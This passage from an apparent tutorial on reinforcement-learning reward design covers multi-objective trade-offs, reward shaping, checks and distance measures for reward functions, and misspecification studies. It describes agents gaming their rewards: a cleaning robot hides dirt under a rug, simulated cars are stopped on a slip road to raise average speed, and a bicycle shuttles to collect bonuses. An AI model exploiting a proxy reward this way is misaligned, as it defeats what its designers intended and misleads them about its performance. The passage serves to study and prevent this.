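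The gap therefore matters where policies have to be deterministic, perhaps because an operator wants the same behaviour every time. It also matters where the value people place on the results, their *utility*, is not a weighted sum. Suppose a trip is worth the energy it saves, unless it takes more than 13 minutes, in which case the passenger misses a flight and the trip is worth nothing. The coin toss has a good average trip, but each passenger gets either A or B. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so the coin toss is worth 0.5 on average, while C is worth 2.9.

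Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, distinguish between applying the utility to the average results over many episodes and applying it to each episode separately. In their example of the per-episode case, chance first gives 4 points to one of two goals, and the agent then chooses which goal gets another 4. The utility is the lower of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first result can always give the second 4 points to the other goal, for a utility of 4. Without that memory, no policy, random or not, achieves an average utility above 2.

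An agent of this kind needs to know its past rewards even after training, which Vamplew and Foale say others had overlooked. But a robot's rewards may come from thermal cameras or motion sensors that exist only in the laboratory. The agent can use a learned model of the reward instead, but then it should train with that model too. In the example, the model would predict 2 points for each goal regardless of the random outcome, so the agent would do better to choose a safe alternative that gives 3 points to each, if there is one.

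### Potential-based shaping with several goals

Potential-based shaping does not change any of this. Mannion and colleagues consider an agent that receives a separate reward for each goal, with a potential-based shaping reward added to each. The cancellation argument in the previous section applies to each goal, with the same condition on final states, so the set of Pareto-optimal policies stays the same. The proof also works if the designer shapes the weighted sum instead.

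Mannion and colleagues tested this in Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine starts in the corner of a grid and looks for one of ten treasures. Each move has a reward of −1. The nearest treasure is one move away and worth 1, the furthest is 19 moves away and worth 124, and each of the ten has its own Pareto-optimal policy. They trained Q-learning agents on 100 different weighted sums of the two rewards and repeated the experiment 30 times. The agents learned only two of the ten policies, those for the nearest and the furthest treasure. Shaping with a good potential made learning faster and shaping with a bad one made it slower, but agents still learned only those two policies. When the researchers changed the treasure values to remove the dents in the Pareto front, agents learned all ten, with or without shaping.

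The eight missing policies are all like C. For example, the treasure 14 moves away is worth 50. A submarine that goes to the furthest treasure 13 times out of 18 and to the nearest the other 5 times also averages 14 moves, but brings back an average of about 90 per trip.

With several agents, shaping did affect the balance between goals. In a simulation, nine agents each set the output of a power generator while a tenth generator made up any shortfall, and all nine learned from one weighted sum of cost, emissions and a penalty for breaking operating limits. In the version that ran continuously, a potential that favoured high output gave the lowest cost, and one that favoured high output from some generators and low output from others gave the lowest emissions. A potential that favoured low output everywhere raised emissions by about 40% compared with no shaping. As with the equilibria in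 the previous section, shaping leaves the set of Pareto-optimal combinations unchanged but can influence where the agents settle. Mannion and colleagues suggest that designers could use this to build in a preference between goals, but designers could also build one in by accident.

### Can a single reward express several goals?

The *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They said that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a general method for maximising it would also handle special cases such as learning with several objectives.

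In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards, a list with one entry, and not the other way round as Silver and colleagues had claimed. They argued that weighted sums miss policies like C and cannot represent strict priorities. They also pointed out that an agent that receives only the total has no basis for adapting when priorities change, whereas one that receives the separate rewards can learn about other trade-offs in advance.

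The argument from policies like C has another weakness besides coin tosses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal. For example, a reward for doing whatever C would do makes C the best policy. But the designer would have to know C already, which leaves little to learn. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies as the goal does. Their reason is that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

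They prove that, by that standard, a single *Markov reward* (one that depends only on the current step) can express a goal combining several rewards only if that goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out strict priorities, maximising the worst result across the goals, and maximising one goal while keeping another above a threshold.

The taxi example shows why a single reward cannot capture a threshold. Suppose the taxi must save at least 3 units of energy on average and should otherwise be as fast as possible. B is better than A because only B meets the requirement. The coin toss between them is better than B because it saves exactly 3 units on average and is faster, at 12 minutes. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the expected return of the coin toss lies halfway between the returns of A and B and so cannot be higher than both. Bowling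 and colleagues use a similar example. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that when a goal has a constraint, the only best policy may be random, as it is here, whereas a single reward always has a deterministic best policy.

Some tasks with only one goal still cannot be expressed by a Markov reward. Abel and colleagues give the example of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller case has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. There are two ways to do this, but any Markov reward that makes both optimal makes either action optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal. Letting the agent remember its earlier choice solves the problem. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable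 reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. They tested random tasks with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward.

Bowling and colleagues showed that the reward hypothesis holds for a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. First, the preferences must rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good. Second, if A is preferred to B and B to C, A must be preferred to C. Third, mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is better. The taxi's energy requirement breaks this axiom. Fourth, if one outcome lies between two others, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good as the middle one. Fifth, discounting must be consistent over time.

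The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about whether preferences that break these axioms are mistakes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single reward can express only goals that people can compare and measure on one scale, and recommends considering other ways of stating goals. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that an agent with incoherent preferences does not have a well-defined purpose. That answer is of little help to a taxi company whose permit limits its average energy use, because the company has to meet the limit whether or not it is rational to want one.

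### Constraints, priorities and sets of policies

A hard constraint lets the designer set a limit directly, such as 3 units of energy per trip, instead of choosing a weight. The training method still has to find the right weight, because the coin toss that meets the taxi's limit is among the best policies for the weighted sum only at λ = 1. It can do this, for example, by adjusting a penalty until the agent keeps within the limit. If the limit applies to the average, individual trips can exceed it, and the agent has no reason to save more energy than the limit requires.

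Under a strict priority order, the agent compares policies on the most important goal and uses the next one only to break ties. In a task with finitely many states and actions, maximizing a weighted sum of the goals gives the same best policy if the weight on the top goal is large enough. But exact ties are rare, so lower goals seldom affect the choice. For example, if safety comes first and every trip carries some risk of injury, the best policy for a taxi is to stay parked.

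Qiu and colleagues favour a rule called *Tchebycheff scalarisation*. It takes the best achievable result on each goal separately, here 10 minutes and 5 units of energy. It then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from these results is smallest. With equal weights, A falls short by 4 units and B by 4 minutes, while C's larger shortfall is 2.5. The rule therefore picks C if policies must be deterministic, but if they may be random it picks the coin toss, which falls short by 2 on each goal. The designer still has to decide how many minutes count as much as a unit of energy. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists this rule among the methods for training language models on several rewards, alongside fixed weights and weights that change during training.

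The designer can also put off choosing the weights and learn a set of policies. *AMOR* (2025), a method for controlling animated characters and robots, trains one policy that takes the weights as an input. It samples many weightings during training, so users can change the weights afterwards without retraining. It still uses weighted sums, so it assumes that the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs, is convex. For the taxi, the designer could choose between a 10-minute trip that saves 1 unit and a 14-minute trip that saves 5, instead of arguing about whether λ should be 0.8 or 1.2.

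## Checking a reward function before training

The taxi calculations above needed no training, only a few possible trips and the return of each. Designers often instead train an agent, watch it, and adjust the reward if they dislike what they see. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this is slow and can mislead. A good reward can look bad because the learning algorithm failed to optimise it, and a bad one can look good because the test did not reveal the fault. Suppose people like outcome A best, then B, then C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

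### Eight checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks that do not depend on the choice of learning algorithm. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. They applied the checks to 19 papers on training agents to drive, and studied ten of these in detail with help from the papers' authors.

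The first check is for unsafe shaping. For each term in the reward, the designer asks whether it measures an outcome people want or a way of getting that outcome. In a driving task, arriving is an outcome, but keeping to the middle of the lane is a way of driving, so a reward for it is a shaping reward. For each shaping term, the designer needs either a method guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, such as potential-based shaping, or a good argument that the term does no harm.

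Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping, two arguably did and four did not. The shaping terms rewarded behaviour such as passing other cars or keeping away from them. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail. None of those eight kept the shaping separate from the original reward or discussed a guarantee. Only one mentioned a harmful effect, which was that its racing cars missed the best line because the reward kept them in the centre of the track. Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the original reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return from each.

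The second check tests whether the reward function ranks trips the way people do. The designer picks two trips that almost everyone would rank the same way and computes their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. The table gives their estimates of the undiscounted returns for four of the papers.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
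|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the CARLA example, the car earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards its destination. On a 1-kilometre route, it has earned 500 points for distance by the time it crashes, plus 3 for picking up speed. It loses 2 points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for wrecking the car. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash higher than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is not the standard. The figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but most of the gaps are too large for those assumptions to change which outcome scores higher.

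This check can also expose subtler faults. If a taxi is rewarded for the share of the route it covers, one that always drops its passenger halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second taxi.

### How much risk does the reward accept?

The third check asks how likely a crash has to be before staying parked scores higher than driving. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. This reward passes the previous check, since a certain crash scores below staying parked. If the car crashes with probability q, driving has an expected return of

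10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

This is above 0 when the crash probability q is below 1/6, so driving scores higher than parking up to that risk. If people accept at most one crash in a million trips, the return for a crash must be about −10 million. Finding the 1/6 threshold is similar to finding λ* in the previous section, except that the weights are fixed and the unknown is the risk.

Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into distances. The intersection reward in the table favours driving even if the car crashes every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine rewards still favours driving with a crash about every kilometre, which is roughly 2,000 times the rate they estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

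A realistic crash penalty might teach an untrained driving agent never to move, because it crashes constantly at first. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty is then temporary shaping, and the original reward keeps the risk tolerance people want. To set the true value, they suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020.

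### Loopholes and warning signs

The fourth check compares a recording of behaviour that looks wrong, such as a bicycle riding in circles, with a version changed as little as possible to remove the fault. The designer computes the return of both, and if the faulty version scores higher, the reward has a loophole. The recording can come from an earlier agent, so the designer can run this check on a revised reward before training on it. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by tuning the rewards.

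The other four checks are quicker. The first is for missing outcomes. If a reward counts only progress, for example, harsh braking lowers the reward only if it slows the car. The second is for outcomes that count twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car. The third is whether a paper fully describes the task, including the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers did. The fourth is whether the reward was designed by trial and error, which is a warning sign. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way.

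### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers are tuning a separate shaping reward, or when an agent's behaviour teaches them something about what they want. In other cases, they warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time the designers happened to use.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this with a small game called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

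Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the number of hunger-free steps during training. They then changed one setting, trained again and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. Comparing four algorithms on 107 reward functions gave values from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 hunger-free steps out of a possible million, while A2C averaged 107.

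Some of this disagreement has other causes. Each score was an average of only ten runs, and noise pushes τ towards 0. Changing γ can also change which policy is best, so it changes the problem as well as the learner. But the largest gaps between settings remained when Booth and colleagues repeated those cases 1,000 times.

They also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this game. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, although the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) ended up with a reward function that made a wrong policy best in at least one layout of the grid.

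To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried but not chosen a reward function that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant chose a reward function that scored 1,031 with DDQN over one that scored 138,092. However, a lead of only 20,000 steps out of a million with a single algorithm counted as overfitting.

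The invalid rewards often arose because participants scored each state by how good it was in itself, as 83% of them did. One chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. These numbers may rank the four states reasonably, but an agent adds up its rewards over time. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 on most steps, while one that goes for food has to walk back whenever it gets thirsty, mostly at −1 per step. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever. Comparing the returns of the two policies would have revealed the problem without training.

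The study covers one small game with a known measure of success, but designers of a driving reward have no such measure to check their work against.

### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Where nobody has a trusted reward to compare with, people can still say which behaviour they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to compute a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of episodes, or gambles between episodes, and a program ranks the same set by return. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

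σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only in the ranking by return, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues add a gamble to the driving example from the risk check. The car has a 90% chance of arriving, for a return of 10, and a 10% chance of crashing, for a return of −50, so the gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

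| Option | Expected return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four options form six pairs. The rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one (the gamble versus staying parked), so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a score of 0.67 could equally come from a harmless disagreement between two similar trips. A perfect score can also mislead. If the crash has a return of −500, the gamble drops to −41, all six pairs agree and σ is 1, but driving still scores higher than parking until the crash probability reaches 1 in 51. The list has to include gambles close to the risk people would accept to reveal this problem.

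Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the episodes in each comparison start from the same state or the same mix of states. Otherwise, the leftover term −Φ(s₀) differs between them and can reverse their ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. With only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 episodes, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficients as well, and to 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort.

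The choices were fairly easy, though. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 hunger-free steps per episode, while the best policy averages about 96. The "expert" was a simulation that ranked episodes by the game's own measure of success, and the recorded times did not include the time needed to produce a ranking. Twelve episodes may also be too few for a precise score. Across 54 reward functions, coefficients from 12 episodes had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 episodes. With 25 episodes, the average correlation was 0.93.

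Muslimani, Du and colleagues set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Everyone saw the return of each sample episode and which episode in each pair the expert preferred. Six people also saw the coefficient, which updated after every change. Agents trained on these six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five people's rewards (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Reported workload was 30% lower with the coefficient.

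The study had so few people that the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the expert was one of the researchers. People also adjusted the weights almost as often with the coefficient (44 times on average) as without it (50 times). Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a smooth approximation of the coefficient that a program can maximise directly. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, maximising this approximation worked at least as well as the standard method of learning a reward from preferences.

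### Measuring the distance from the original reward

A designer who trusts the original reward can use it as the reference instead of asking people for rankings. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains that subtracting one reward function from the other does not show whether they rank policies in the same order. The difference is large if every reward is multiplied by 1,000, even though the order stays the same. It is small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank the policies in opposite orders.

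Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores both scale and potential-based shaping. Its first step converts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently at random. The formula takes the reward for a move, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. The last term is the same for every move. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes the averages by exactly the amount needed to cancel it.

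The second step takes a sample of moves and computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if their standard forms are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

Suppose a robot is either in a hall or at its charging dock and can stay or move at each step. The original reward is 1 for each step it stays at the dock, and γ is 0.9. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for entering the dock. Another uses a potential of 3.33 at the dock and 0 in the hall, which also adds 3 for entering but subtracts 3.33 for leaving. The table shows each reward with its standard form in brackets, calculated with all four moves weighted equally.

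| Move | Original | With bonus of 3 | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in hall | 0 (−0.225) | 0 (−1.05) | 0 (−0.225) |
| Hall to dock | 0 (0.225) | 3 (1.05) | 3 (0.225) |
| Dock to hall | 0 (−0.725) | 0 (−0.05) | −3.33 (−0.725) |
| Stay at dock | 1 (0.725) | 1 (0.05) | 0.67 (0.725) |

The potential leaves the standard form unchanged, so its distance from the original is 0. The bonus has a correlation of about 0.34 and a distance of about 0.57. It also changes the best policy. From the dock, a robot that stays there earns 10 in total, while one that keeps leaving and returning earns about 14.2.

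With a bonus of 2, the distance is still about 0.45, but staying at the dock is again the best policy. Because the distance rises gradually with the bonus while the best policy changes abruptly at a bonus of about 2.1, a designer can't pick one distance as a safe limit.

Gleave and colleagues proved that if an agent follows the best policy for the other reward, the original return it loses is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ). D is the distance between the two rewards, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the original reward, and K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. The limit is loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and ‖R‖ = 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 160, though an agent that earned 1 at every step would collect just 100.

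EPIC can detect differences between rewards that training an agent would not reveal. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid, one of which heavily penalized stepping off a "cliff". When every move went as intended, both rewards had the same best policy, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. If the agent sometimes slipped, the best policy under the cliff reward took a safer route.

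The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which moves are in the sample. In a maze, Gleave and colleagues tested a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Agents trained on it did very badly. Yet the distance was only 0.017 with moves from an agent acting at random and almost 0 with moves from an expert, because neither went near the spot often enough. Mixing the two kinds of behaviour raised the distance to 0.397. A small distance is therefore weak evidence against a loophole if the sample leaves out the places where one might be.

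### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC combines states at random, so its averages include impossible moves, such as a robot jumping across a room. This matters most for learned rewards, which may give meaningless values for moves unlike any in their training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed a distance called DARD that uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic moves.

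In a simulated robot-arm task, agents trained on one learned reward had an average true return of 82.3, while agents trained on another had 32.8. The worse reward was slightly closer to the true one by EPIC distance (0.165 against 0.182), but the better reward was closer by DARD distance (0.050 against 0.064). However, DARD needs a good model of the environment, and the environment must not change much after training. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable where all nearby moves have almost the same reward. This can happen when time steps are very short and the agent is rewarded for being close to the goal, a common choice for shaping.

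Skalse and colleagues' STARC distances also ignore differences between reward functions that don't change the expected reward of any action. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 in one state and 0 in the other has the same expected value as a reward of 5 in both, so both reward functions rank policies in the same order. STARC gives them a distance of 0, which EPIC does not guarantee. STARC converts each reward function to a standard form that removes such differences and potential-based shaping, divides it by its size, and then measures the distance between the results. For one version of STARC, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a distance near 0 means the two reward functions rank policies in nearly the same order, a distance near 1 means they rank them in nearly the opposite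 order, and a distance near 0.5 means the two orders have little relation.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance limits the worst-case loss from above and below, so a small distance rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that optimising the wrong reward can do harm. Their result covers all pairs of policies, not just the best ones. They also show that EPIC provides neither limit under their definition of loss, which differs from the one Gleave and colleagues used.

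These stronger guarantees apply to one environment at a time. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower limit for every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and every policy earns the same reward. EPIC may therefore suit a designer who does not know where the agent will be used, and STARC one who knows the environment well.

All three distances need a reference reward, so they are most useful for checking a bonus that is only meant to speed up learning. For such a bonus, any distance above 0 calls for a closer look. A penalty for energy use is meant to change the order of the policies, so the distance will be above 0 even if the penalty works as intended, and the distance can't show whether people want the new order. To check that, or when the original reward is itself in doubt, the designer needs human rankings and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient,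 or at least a few trips whose returns someone has worked out by hand.

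## How the mismatch grows and shows during training

The checks in the previous section cover only behaviour that someone has recorded, sampled or imagined. Training can produce other behaviour, so the designer also has to watch the agent while it learns. The usual training curve is little help because it plots the shaped return, which rises both when the agent gets better at the task and when it gets better at collecting bonuses.

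### What to log

Logging the original return and each shaping term separately removes this ambiguity. The table shows such a log for Klassen's bicycle, which receives a reward of -1 per move and a bonus of 3 for each move along the line towards the goal.

| Behaviour | Original return | Bonuses | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ride to the goal | 97 | 9 | 106 |
| Shuttling for 300 steps | −300 | 450 | 150 |

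If early agents ride to the goal and later ones shuttle, the shaped return rises from 106 to 150, which looks like progress, but the original return falls from 97 to −300.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking successes, broken constraints and each reward component as well as the total reward. *RF-Agent* (2026), which describes a system for writing reward functions automatically, states that if a component hardly changes during training, the agent cannot optimise it as written.

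A larger reward component doesn't necessarily have more effect on the agent's choices. A component that adds 100 to the value of every action makes no difference, while a bonus worth 3 for turning left and nothing for turning right may determine which way the agent turns. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) therefore had agents learn a separate value estimate for each component. These add up to the usual estimate, so the agent still chooses actions as usual. A component's *influence* is how much the agent's choice would change without it, which they approximate from a single step of policy improvement. On eight simulated control tasks, agents learned clearly worse with the simplest version of the method, but a version with two corrections matched the standard algorithm.

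It also helps to count key events, such as goals reached, crashes and bonuses collected. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5-by-5 grid with a bin, four pieces of dirt and a robot that can either carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The robot's reward came from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt. After 500 episodes of training, the sensor reading reached 23 out of a possible 24, but the robot delivered nothing to the bin. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in one of three places, so

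rise in sensor reading = dirt delivered + dirt covered + dirt still carried at the end

The last two counts therefore exactly measure the gap between the sensor and the real task. An identity like this can also expose errors in the log. The grid starts with 20 clean cells, so a reading of 23 means that three pieces had disappeared from view, but Osei's tally for this robot lists only two.

### Why early agreement is no assurance

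A mismatch shows up as a shaped return that keeps rising while the original return stalls or falls, often after both have risen together. In a language-model experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the more trustworthy of two scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the other kept rising to 72%.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens. The explanation applies to a very small example in which an agent can work, collect a bonus or make a mistake at every step. The original reward is 1 for working, 0 for collecting the bonus and −3 for a mistake, and shaping adds 2 for collecting the bonus. The agent starts out acting at random, and training always shifts its behaviour in the direction that raises the shaped reward fastest.

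| Stage of training | Work | Bonus | Mistakes | Original reward per step | Shaped reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.67 | 0 |
| No mistakes left | 44% | 56% | 0% | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 2 |

At first the agent replaces mistakes with a mixture of work and bonus collecting, which raises both rewards in exact proportion. A designer who measured their correlation at this stage would find it perfect. Once the agent makes no more mistakes, it can collect more bonuses only by working less, and the original reward falls.

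In larger tasks, the possible behaviours fill a many-sided shape. Training moves the behaviour towards higher shaped reward until it reaches a side, then along that side, and the original reward may fall on the way. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly this path. In small environments with randomly generated pairs of rewards, they trained on one reward and measured the other, which rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The pattern is therefore common, but designers do not pick rewards at random, so the figure doesn't predict how often it will occur in real projects.

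### When to stop training

If the original return is available, the designer can save copies of the agent during training and keep the one with the highest original return. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a simple formula for how two scores change. The true score peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the training score rises from 0.847 to 0.969. Stopping when noisy measurements of the true score no longer improved gave an average true score of 0.560. Applying the same rule to the training score gave an average true score of 0.547 and took about twice as many steps. The difference is small, but the true score declines slowly in this example.

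Without the original return, the designer needs some other limit on how far the two rewards can differ. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference as an angle, a relative of the STARC distance that runs from 0° (the same order of policies) to 180° (the opposite order). If the designer believes the angle is at most θ, training should stop when

(gain in shaped return) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (size of the shaped reward)

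The change in behaviour is the distance between the frequencies with which the old and new policies take each action in each state. In the example with work, bonuses and mistakes, the angle is about 25° and the right-hand side is about 1.6. The left-hand side is 3.7 while the agent is eliminating mistakes and 0.7 afterwards, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak.

The rule prevented the fall in all their experiments, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even if the true one would still have improved. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Stopping also doesn't correct the reward. In the example, the agent stops at an original reward of 0.44 per step, when it could earn 1 by always working.

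### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that stands in for an objective that is harder to measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxies and trained agents on them. They then scored the agents on a *true reward* that training had not used. They worked with four simulations:

- In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers.
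- In the COVID simulation, it tightens, loosens or keeps the restrictions on a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.
- In the glucose simulation, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in reward functions. In a *misweighting*, the reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* error, it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a *scope* error, it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

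| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
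| COVID | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which they call a *phase transition*. This transition occurs between separately trained agents of different sizes, not necessarily within one training run, so results from smaller agents may not predict the failure of a larger one.

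In the best-known case, cars from a slip road merge onto a highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the highway traffic only slightly. Large networks learned to stop the cars they controlled on the slip road. The far more numerous highway cars no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

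In the COVID simulation, large networks imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but ignored the political backlash against restrictions that the public sees no reason for. How to judge the glucose case depends more on whose interests count. Large networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, while the true reward measured the cost to a patient who could not easily afford it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed these roles in a glucose simulation, with health as the true reward and a misspecified proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin.

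Four of the nine proxies did no harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks shot less but survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more points. Still, some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

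The other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, was harmless when network size varied. But when Pan and colleagues varied the length of training, the true reward rose at first and then fell. So a proxy can pass one test and fail another. Three of the four misweightings and one of the four ontological errors did no harm, but nine hand-made cases are too few to rank the kinds of error by danger.

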